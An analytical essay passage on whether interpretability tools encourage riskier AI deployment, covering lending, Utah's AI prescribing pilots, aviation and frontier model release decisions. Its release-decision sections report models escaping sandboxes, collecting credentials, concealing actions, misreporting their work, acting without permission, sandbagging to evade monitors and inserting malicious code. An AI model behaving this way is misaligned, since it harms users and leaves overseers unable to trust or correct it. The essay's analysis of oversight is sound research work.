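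Nanda is less certain about what might happen if AI systems themselves did the equivalent of thousands of years of expert research. By late 2026, AI was already doing a growing share of research at the leading companies, so this exception matters more than when Nanda wrote. But 2026 tests by Karvonen and colleagues provide no evidence that the tools have become reliable yet.

Nanda still values interpretability because its errors may differ from those of other methods. If a behavioural test and an interpretability check each catch 80% of faulty models, and their misses are unrelated, only 4 of the 100 faulty models in the example will pass both. Two clean results then lower the risk from 10% to about 0.5%, which is within the 1% limit, while one clean result would leave it above the limit. If both miss the same 20 models, the second clean result adds nothing and the risk stays above 2%.

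Interpretability and behavioural tests can also support each other. One of Nanda's suggestions for strengthening behavioural tests is to edit a model's written reasoning so that it concludes the model isn't being tested, and then watch what the model does. An interpretability tool could then show whether the model's internal activity still represents the situation as a test. But if the interpretability check covers only a test that the model has recognised, both methods are likely to miss the same faults.

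## Is poor interpretability holding back AI in high-stakes fields?

Better interpretability can encourage more use of AI only where models go unused because they are opaque, meaning that nobody can tell how they work. Suppose 60 of 100 hospitals already use a sepsis model, 25 can't afford it or lack the right software, and 15 refuse it because it is opaque. If a trusted inspection tool persuades all 15 to adopt the model, use rises by a quarter. If the tool also halves the chance of failure, the offset fraction is 0.25. But if only 10 hospitals use the model and 60 refuse it because it is opaque, the same tool could raise use sevenfold, and the offset fraction would be 6.

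Such neat counts aren't available for real fields, but laws, supervisors' guidance and pilot agreements show what a company must do before it can use AI more widely. Explaining the model is only sometimes one of the requirements.

### Lending

The best-known claim that opacity blocks the use of AI comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical jobs because nobody can fully limit what it might do, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He added that opacity is also a legal obstacle in mortgage lending, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

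The legal obstacle is much easier to remove than the safety problem. US law entitles rejected loan applicants to the specific reasons, such as a short credit history, and a tool like SHAP can produce a plausible list for even a very complex model. To limit the model's errors, a lender would have to know how the model will treat applicants unlike any it has seen, which current methods can't reliably show. If regulators and courts accept these lists of reasons, lenders could start using models whose errors they still can't limit.

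Amodei gives no figures for how much opacity limits the use of AI, and Anthropic would gain from solving the problem. He writes in the essay that the company will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations highly. So he sees the same research as a way to make AI safer and to win customers. It may win customers before there is a reliable "MRI for AI", which Amodei expected to take five to ten years.

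Bank supervisors, meanwhile, are asking for less. US regulators' guidance on how banks should check their models dated from 2011. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group, told the White House science office that clarifying the guidance would reduce barriers to adopting AI. That suggests some banks were holding back. But the association also called the guidance an effective foundation (CBA, 2025), and a lobby group has reason to exaggerate how much rules hinder its members.

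The regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests interpretability measures as one way to check a model's design, alongside comparing it with other models. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the same guidance to national banks, withdraws a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, and mentions plans to ask for information on how banks use AI.

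If supervisors don't insist on an explanation, the lack of one isn't holding back much AI use. The new guidance does include a useful precaution against risk compensation, which is to check models more strictly when they have more exposure, measured for example by the size of the portfolio that depends on them. A bank that followed this advice would check a model more thoroughly as it used the model more.

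### Where simple formulas still decide

*AI as Normal Technology*, written by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives broader evidence that opacity matters. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 ways organisations predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these organisations use decades-old statistical formulas with a few hand-picked inputs. None uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think a major reason is safety, because it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave in use.

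We would expect this if opacity were holding AI back, but there are other explanations. A court may keep an old formula because it is cheap and the staff know it, or because a complex model would predict no better from the few facts available. Opacity also doesn't always keep a product out of use. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis predictor without noticing the problem with antibiotics, and the predictor overwhelmed their physicians with false alerts.

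Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly for reasons unrelated to how well they understand it. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work. A hospital with a perfect explanation of its sepsis model would still have to retrain staff and change its routines. Any risk compensation could therefore take years to appear.

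Where a formula already makes the decisions, an inspection tool could lead an organisation to replace a formula its staff can read with a network they can't, though the number of decisions might not increase. The bank in the earlier example uses a formula to decide 100,000 loans a year. The formula fails badly 100 times, at a cost of $20,000 each, so the expected harm is $2 million. A complex model would make only 80 ordinary failures, but it has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would harm another 1,000 borrowers at the same cost each. Its expected harm is $2.6 million, made up of $1.6 million from ordinary failures and $1 million from the possible fault.

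The switch reduces harm only if inspection brings the chance of a hidden fault below 2%. If the bank switches because it wrongly believes a clean result has met that threshold, it adds $600,000 a year in expected harm without deciding any more loans. A study that counted only the number of loans would find no risk compensation.

### Medicine without explanations

Opacity has kept much less AI out of medicine than Amodei's essay might suggest. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. JCOTS, a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, found that people often don't know how such systems turn inputs into outputs. It also found that few rules require developers to disclose standard information about their models, and that many clinical tools lack external validation. Many hospitals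 buy these tools even though they may therefore have to rely on developers' claims about accuracy.

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Good evidence of results can take the place of an explanation, so a regulator that has such evidence about an AI system may not need an interpretability tool before allowing wider use.

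In autumn 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who haven't seen a doctor about their acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In a second stage of 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third stage, physicians review only a weekly sample. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month, so price is unlikely to keep many patients away.

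The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out a somewhat different schedule, with two physicians checking each prescription at first, weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples in the third. Moving on depends on more than the number of patients. Before physicians stop approving each prescription in advance, they must have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases. The system must also have missed no "hard stops", which are patients it has to turn away or refer to a physician, such as children, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

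None of these conditions concerns interpretability. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the state asks for evidence in a company's first proposal that the product works and for a plan to monitor it, but not for an explanation of how the model reaches its answers. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes a longer proposal that covers the product's technical foundation, and a stage in which officials try to make the product fail. Reviewers may have asked how the model works at that point. But a better explanation wouldn't get Nolla to the next stage any sooner.

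Utah also limits the harm an opaque model can do by limiting what it can prescribe. Nolla's system chooses from a short list of mild creams and gels and can't prescribe pills. Because its worst possible mistake is choosing the wrong cream or gel, people have less need to understand how the model works internally.

Agreement with physicians is an imperfect test, though. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If they saw each recommendation before forming their own view, some may have gone along with it, as many clinicians did with the biased model in the chest X-ray experiment. Utah expects companies to compare how often physicians disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. That comparison is fair only if the physicians judge each case before they see the AI's answer. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is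 also Nolla's chief medical advisor, which raises the same doubts about independence as Boeing's in-house certifiers did.

The pilot's early stages are also too small to rule out rare failures. If 500 patients receive prescriptions without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but to show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the state would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. In emergency care, it couldn't safely collect those cases by letting the system make the decisions.

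Utah has kept emergency care and controlled drugs out of its prescribing pilots. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it has not permanently ruled out any use, but requires more evidence as the risk rises. Interpretability could speed up deployment most in these riskier uses. A regulator that can't wait for evidence from 30,000 emergencies might accept an inspection of the model in place of some of it. The regulator would then be relying on an inspection that found no faults, in a setting where a missed fault could kill people.

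### What Utah's doctors objected to

Utah's first prescribing pilot shows that people can have strong doubts about an AI system without asking how it works internally. Since October 2025, Doctronic has been testing a system that renews existing prescriptions for common long-term conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes their main concern as the system authorising refills without the necessary clinical oversight. Officials refused because a physician was still approving every refill, and they invited the board to review how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

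An interpretability report might have reassured the board, but it wouldn't have provided the oversight its members wanted. The state has also removed two drugs from the list and tightened the agreement's rule on when physicians can stop approving each refill in advance. Doctronic originally needed 250 refills in total. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record with one group no longer counts toward relaxing the checks on another.

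Within a year of its first pilot, Utah had gone from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it start new ones. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warns of scope creep, in which people approve one use of AI and soon have far more AI in healthcare than they had planned. AI use can grow this way without the system becoming safer or easier to understand. If Utah introduced a tool for inspecting the AI next year and AI prescribing then doubled, much of the increase might have happened without it.

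### Aviation and the EU's AI Act

Flight software is a better candidate for a field where opacity blocks AI. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on airliners, developers trace their code back to written requirements so that a reviewer can see why each part is there. Nobody can do this for the millions of numbers in a trained network. A tool that translated a network into steps engineers could check against requirements might allow networks to do jobs that are currently closed to them, but a tool that only ranked the network's inputs would fall far short of this.

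The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Many uses in lending and medicine count as high-risk. A vendor might be able to meet the requirement with clear instructions and a reasonable account of what a score means, without anyone understanding the network.

The Act also contains many other requirements, including on data, record-keeping and human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it credible that rules for high-risk AI are so burdensome that they could lead to "runaway bureaucracy". If so, a good interpretability tool may increase the use of AI less than its makers hope. A vendor can't sell its product after meeting only one of many requirements, although the tool could matter a great deal to a vendor that has already met all the others.

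### Could interpretability speed up deployment anyway?

Interpretability could also increase the use of AI where nobody was hesitating to deploy it. Critch, whose 2020 paper gave robustness a low score for helping to prevent disaster, later argued that advances in AI safety almost always speed up AI development. A company that learns to control its models can immediately use that knowledge to ship products and build better tools for its engineers. Critch's argument included interpretability, because developers who understand their models can improve them faster, and this could intensify races between companies.

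The company Sieve's fix for a model that ignored instructions in long prompts is a small example. Customers may use such a model more because it works better, even if they never thought it was dangerous. Exposure then rises without risk compensation, since nobody is responding to greater safety. If the model also has a more serious fault that the fix didn't touch, total harm may rise too. For now, interpretability could increase exposure more in this way than through risk compensation, because its methods have a better record of controlling models than of finding hidden faults.

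Critch's "almost always" is hard to check because it rests on long experience of the field and a few examples. Critch isn't opposed to safety research, but advises researchers to think about who will use their results and how. Critch also accepts that faster development can sometimes be safer, for instance because a long delay might let so much computing power build up that a new system could suddenly become very powerful.

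Some readers objected that certain technical work clearly encourages caution. One cited researchers who publicly showed how easily people could strip the safeguards from an open model. Another replied that this work helps because it is public, and that a company could use the same findings privately to get around safeguards. The same may be true of interpretability. Customers and regulators can become more careful when outside auditors publish a fault, but if a company finds the fault in private, the discovery may only help it finish the product.

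Other objectors accept that safety work speeds up AI development but deny that this makes the work harmful. One reader argued that if AI is more likely to cause disaster by pursuing the wrong goals than by obeying the wrong people, making it obedient helps on balance, even if powerful systems arrive sooner. Another said that having stayed out of such research will be little comfort if powerful AI arrives anyway and nobody knows how to make it safe. These are good reasons to continue the research, but a hospital or a bank can't use them to decide how much further to deploy a model after inspecting it.

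### Are developers holding back?

Companies already sell opaque models to more than a billion people. A commenter on Trammell's model of risk compensation concluded that it might not apply to AI. Developers weren't showing any meaningful restraint, the commenter reasoned, so safety work would be almost pure gain.

The commenter thought developers might show restraint later, but still expected much safety work to help. Once developers are holding back, the greatest danger may be that one of them underestimates the risk and goes ahead. Suppose five developers each have a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases is 41%. If better evidence cuts each developer's chance of error to 2%, the chance of a release falls to about 10%. But if all five rely on the same faulty tool, they could all make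 the same mistake.

Trammell replied that it wasn't obvious whether risk compensation would matter much for AI, but still guessed that developers would hold back more once systems promised enormous benefits at a large risk. If most safety work already helps people judge the danger, risk compensation is a reason to keep it that way. Another commenter concluded that when people greatly overestimate what a safety project has achieved, correcting them is worth the effort. For interpretability, that would mean publishing a tool's failures as prominently as its successes.

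This debate is about developers, but customers can hold back even when developers don't. A company may offer its model to every hospital while most hospitals keep it out of treatment decisions. Amodei's examples from finance and safety-critical work fit this kind of restraint by customers. So even if developers are already releasing everything they can, a trusted inspection tool could still lead customers to use their models for more dangerous work.

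### What would the new use replace?

Whether that would be bad depends on how the work is done now. In lending, the most likely change is from a readable formula to a complex model. The formula's failures are fairly well known, so the bank should require strong evidence before it switches. But some applicants whom the formula wrongly rejects might get loans under a more accurate model, and they would lose out if the bank kept the formula just because it is easy to explain.

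A model's value in a hospital depends largely on how patients would do without it. A sepsis predictor may save lives overall despite its mistakes. But if the hospital uses it to cut the number of nurses watching patients, the hospital loses some of its protection against those mistakes. An explanation of the model can't show whether patients will be better off overall, so the hospital should also compare how they do with and without the model.

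Nolla says its service will help people who would otherwise wait a long time or go without treatment, and for them even an imperfect prescription may be an improvement. But for someone who would have seen a dermatologist, the app replaces a visit in which the doctor might have noticed something more serious than acne. Nolla hopes the app will give dermatologists more time for patients at risk of skin cancer, which would be a real benefit. A trusted interpretability tool would change little in this pilot, but it might later help the company get permission to prescribe stronger drugs.

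Opacity hasn't stopped companies from putting neural networks in control of cars. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how developers spent more than two decades gradually moving to more realistic conditions, with safety concerns limiting each expansion. An inspection tool might shorten that process if regulators accepted it in place of some of the test driving. The cars would replace human drivers, who crash often, so faster deployment could save lives even with some risk compensation.

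Airliners are at the other extreme. Opacity probably holds AI back more in flight control than in any of these other fields, so a trusted interpretability tool could increase AI use the most there. But a neural network would replace software and pilots that already have an excellent safety record, so almost any fault the tool missed would make flying more dangerous than it is now.

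## How has interpretability evidence affected decisions to release AI models?

No public document shows a developer releasing a model sooner or more widely because an interpretability check found nothing wrong. Anthropic has released several models after examining their internal workings and finding worrying signs. OpenAI said it cancelled a release in September 2026 because of the model's behaviour in tests. The clearest examples of safety work leading to wider use involve safeguards such as filters and monitoring.

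Most of this evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

### What the companies' policies accept as evidence

OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sorts dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, into levels. It requires the risks of a model that reaches the High level to be "sufficiently minimized" before OpenAI deploys it. At the Critical level, the risks must also be sufficiently minimized during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

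OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" doesn't specify what evidence would show that the company had met this goal, so an interpretability result that showed no problems could count. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions that applied in 2025, came closer to requiring such evidence. Once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals, and include evidence about the model's alignment. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied first on automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning, but the company acknowledged that it might need other methods once models could reason in ways that people couldn't monitor.

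*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the independent evaluator METR, reports that developers also tend to commit to stopping development if a dangerous capability appears before the right protections are ready. They can resume once they have the protections, so better safety is supposed to lead to more deployment.

Whether this is harmful depends on how low the developer requires the risk to be. In the earlier dangerous valley example, a policy that allowed deployment at just under a 10% chance of disaster would have harmed society, while one that required less than 0.2% would not. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" could mean either threshold.

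### What Anthropic found inside its models

In September 2025, Anthropic researchers checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests only because it recognised them as tests. When they suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent a situation as artificial, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This gave Anthropic reason to trust its tests less, but the company still released the model and described it as its best aligned so far.

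The findings about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable model yet, were more worrying. Early versions escaped from sandboxes, collected login credentials, copied data without permission and covered up what they had done, according to *Overview*, a set of third-party notes on the system card. The final version did these things far less often. Anthropic's behavioural audit of 2,300 sessions also found improvements on nearly all of about 30 measures.

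Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity, as described in *Section 4a*, from the same notes. When the model was doing something forbidden, they regularly found patterns associated with rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of these. Occasionally, the activity also suggested that the model was working out how a grader would score it, without writing this down. The researchers found no coherent harmful goal but concluded that the remaining risk was not negligible.

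The patterns of concealment are more informative than the failure to find a harmful goal, because interpretability is better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. They also show why Anthropic couldn't rely on the model's written reasoning alone. But they can be as ambiguous as a feature for flattery, since the model may only have been processing a situation in which hiding something was possible.

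Interpretability researchers also had a formal role in one decision about Mythos Preview. Before Anthropic's staff could use the model in tools that let it act on its own, a team that included alignment and interpretability specialists had 24 hours to test it. This is the clearest sign so far that interpretability can affect what a developer does with a model. But the decision concerned internal use, and a day is very little time to search a large network for faults.

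Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In the system card, Anthropic reported that the model behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview but better than most of Anthropic's other models. It sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete users' tasks, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low.

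This finding didn't stop the release, but it should help engineers repair the model. If a model deletes a user's files because it misunderstood the rules, engineers can state the rules more clearly. But if the model already represents the deletion as forbidden, clearer rules may do little, and engineers need to change how it responds to them.

Most of these findings revealed problems, so they don't fit the simplest worry about interpretability, which is that a clean result will make a developer bolder. But finding problems could also reassure people. A release committee may find a fault less alarming once researchers have described it in detail, even if nobody has fixed it. Publishing the fault may also make the company look thorough, which could encourage customers to trust the model. There is no evidence that either effect occurred at Anthropic, but a study that looked only for clean results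 would miss both.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

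Jain gave the Wall Street Journal more detail. The model did worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

Both problems concern the model's actions and its statements to people, so behavioural tests were decisive in OpenAI's public account. OpenAI may also have looked inside the model, but an engineer could find these faults without doing so, by comparing the model's report of its work with a log of its actions.

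The decision probably hurt OpenAI commercially. Zeff writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI cancelled the model the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Some people will suspect a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful. Jackson thinks OpenAI must have known that investors were reacting badly to news about model safety, which makes a stunt less likely.

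OpenAI had a finished model that it could have sold, but withheld it because of the danger. This matters for the theory of risk compensation because Trammell thought developers might show this kind of restraint later. A developer in that position could respond strongly to reassurance. If an interpretability tool had persuaded OpenAI that the model's false reports were harmless slips, the company could have released the model within weeks.

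OpenAI had accepted other warning signs when it released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol.

But GPT-6 Astra was also harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from this that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment other than reading its written reasoning.

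Interpretability is an obvious substitute for other evidence that has got worse, so a release committee may give it more weight even if interpretability itself has not improved.

Behavioural tests can also give false assurance. Jackson describes an AISI report published on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into shared projects. OpenAI's tests and AISI's covered different situations, so both sets of results could be accurate. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added a warning to its system card that seeing no failures in its tests didn't show the model was reliable in other settings.

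### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

Jackson reports that after the cancellation, OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety failings. The base model is the network before developers train it to behave in particular ways, so OpenAI was proposing to change the later training rather than start again.

On October 26, OpenAI published a system card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model respected warnings and avoided deceiving users. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation.

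OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those where the model carries out tasks on its own, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through these results and is much more worried by them than OpenAI is. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

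OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for two reasons, one of which was dishonest reporting. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which still did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a mild form of dishonest reporting, leaving out obstacles. GPT-6.2 Astra may have improved a great deal on the cancelled model, but OpenAI's summary compares it only with GPT-6 Astra, the last released version, so readers of the summary can't tell how much of the fault OpenAI removed.

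OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to the model and improved its internal security. The day after the system card came out, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's layers of protection as alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. Interpretability isn't on that list, though OpenAI could use it to assess alignment. The company also said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

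OpenAI could therefore have released the model because it was safer, because the protection around it was better, or because OpenAI was more willing to accept the remaining faults. Only the last would mean that OpenAI had lowered its standards. But better protection could also have made OpenAI willing to release a model whose own behaviour it would otherwise have found unacceptable, which would be risk compensation.

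### When safeguards led to wider release

OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows in more detail how safeguards affect decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the biggest on August 28 under new safety and security requirements.

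OpenAI's tests could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release to do more testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI first released the model to a limited group of organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days. It kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

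Whether the safeguards led OpenAI to take more risk depends on the starting point. Restarting a large training run clearly added risk compared with the pause, but each run was probably less risky than in July because OpenAI was doing the same kind of work with better protection. A fairer comparison is with what OpenAI would have done in September without the new safeguards. It might have stayed paused, or it might have gone back to its old methods.

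Anthropic used safeguards to offer the same model to two groups of customers. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary, reports that selected partners got Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, which had extra precautions. Anthropic warned that these precautions weren't perfect. It released the next version the same way. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that version's system card, says that Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with added classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs.

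Safeguards like these can be very effective and total harm can still rise. Suppose a model used by 100 partner organisations is released publicly, with new filters that cut the chance of serious failure per use by 99%. If use increases 1,000-fold, total harm is ten times as high as before. The filters would have to cut the chance of failure by 99.9% to keep total harm from rising. The release may still be worthwhile, because the benefits also multiply.

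Filters may also do nothing about some of the faults. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5, since they are the same underlying model. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking wouldn't stop the model from recklessly deleting files during routine office work. Public release therefore exposed many more people to the reckless behaviour that interpretability researchers had examined, even if the filters blocked all misuse.

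When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it described its safeguards as a way to deliver the models "safely and at scale, around the world". This directly states that the company built the safeguards partly to make large-scale release possible, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have sold the models to fewer people without them.

In August 2026, Anthropic also insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work. Of these records, Anthropic's statement comes closest to showing a developer use confidence in its safety work to justify its pace. But the safety measures go well beyond interpretability, and Anthropic might have kept the same pace without that confidence.

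### Did human feedback make companies bolder?

An older example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Trammell suggested in 2024 that by making models more reliable, RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, ones.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended it in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF had made little difference to companies' revenue by then, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress more sudden once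 they realised their mistake. He saw RLHF as a necessary first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge.

Nobody can directly check what companies would have done without RLHF, and Christiano had an obvious reason to think well of the research. But Microsoft's release of its badly behaved Bing chatbot gives his argument some support, since it suggests at least one large company wasn't waiting for a well-behaved model.

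RLHF also made models better at following instructions, which customers wanted whether or not they were worried about safety, so much of the growth in use that followed may have come from a better product. That growth would increase exposure without risk compensation, as with Sieve's fix for long prompts. Interpretability is easier in principle to separate from usefulness, because researchers can inspect a model without changing it, but developers will often use what they learn to improve the product as well.

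### What release records can prove

Developers write their own system cards and choose what to include. A company has little reason to disclose that a clean result made it less careful. It may also say nothing about a model it has dropped, since an unreleased model doesn't need a system card. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because a newspaper reported the cancellation and OpenAI then confirmed it. Interpretability could therefore have stopped other releases, or encouraged some, without the published records showing it.

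Even a completely honest report of an inspection's findings wouldn't be enough to show how they affected the decision to release a model. Three developers could inspect similar models, find no serious fault, release them, and publish identical accounts, even though the inspections affected their decisions very differently.

| Developer | Plan before the inspection | Decision after it | Effect on exposure |
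|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public release | Public release | None |
| B | 100 partner organisations | Public release | Large increase |
| C | Public release with access to users' email | Public release without email access | Decrease |

Only developer B has taken more risk because its model looked safer. Developer C has become more cautious, perhaps because the inspectors noticed something that worried them but was too minor to count as a fault. Outsiders would need the information in the first column to tell the three developers apart, and no system card for these models is known to provide it.

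The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that interpretability hasn't made releases riskier. It is better evidence that developers don't yet treat an interpretability result that finds no problems as enough to justify a release. Anthropic and OpenAI both put a lot of effort into behavioural tests and external safeguards, which would be strange if they thought interpretability alone could show that a model was safe to release.

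Anthropic could make reviews like its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview more informative by recording its plan for each model beforehand, then publishing how often the review team delayed a model or changed a plan, and which kind of evidence persuaded the team. If interpretability findings often led to tighter limits and clean results rarely led to looser ones, that would be good evidence that the inspections made Anthropic more careful. If the team had never delayed a model, outsiders would have reason to question whether it had the power to do so.

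## How do competition and regulation change the effect?

Trammell's model has a single lab, but real AI developers compete, and one that waits for better safety evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't. Rivalry can make risk compensation worse or remove it, depending mostly on whether the rivals were already using their riskiest systems. Regulation can make products safer, but a weak safety rule aimed at the wrong company can leave them less safe than no rule.

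### When rivals turn a safety gain into a loss

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to use a risky technology such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. States gain knowledge over time, and one that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without risk, so states have a good reason to wait.

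How long the states wait depends on hostility, which in the model means how bad losing the race is compared with suffering a disaster. In one example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster and one state starts ahead. If the powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states hold back, using only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. The race then has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster.

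Suppose researchers cut the risk of the powerful version from 22% to 16%. Both states now use the most powerful version they have straight away, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%. Neither state was using the powerful version before, so the improvement didn't reduce any existing risk and only made them more willing to use it.

If losing is 60% as bad as a disaster, the states use their most powerful versions even at a 22% risk, and the race has a 24% chance of ending in disaster. The same research lowers that chance to 17% in this case. In this model, hostility makes safety research more likely to help because hostile rivals have less restraint left to give up, but it never makes the race itself safer.

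The laggard's ability also affects how much risk states take. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it waits. If hostility is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard takes the risk, and the leader may also take more risk to end the race first. In that case, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, because a laggard that catches up can compete with technology it understands better.

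*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that those who fell behind took more risk. This supports the idea that a company that is behind may take risks out of desperation. But participants bore the risk of their own choices, whereas much of the harm from an AI company's risky choices would fall on other people.

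AI companies that already sell everything they can are more like the hostile states, so better interpretability should mostly make their products safer. The danger is greater when several companies have each built the same kind of system and are all withholding it. A modest improvement in interpretability could persuade one of them to release its system, and the others might follow to avoid losing customers.

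### What an inspection can tell a rival

Interpretability might also show how capable a model is, for instance by revealing a skill that ordinary tests missed. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied when this sort of information makes a race more dangerous.

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each have a certain amount of capability and must give up one unit of performance for every unit of safety. The developer with the better performance wins and releases its system, and its safety is the chance that the release goes well. If the release goes well, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.2. If it causes a disaster, both get 0.

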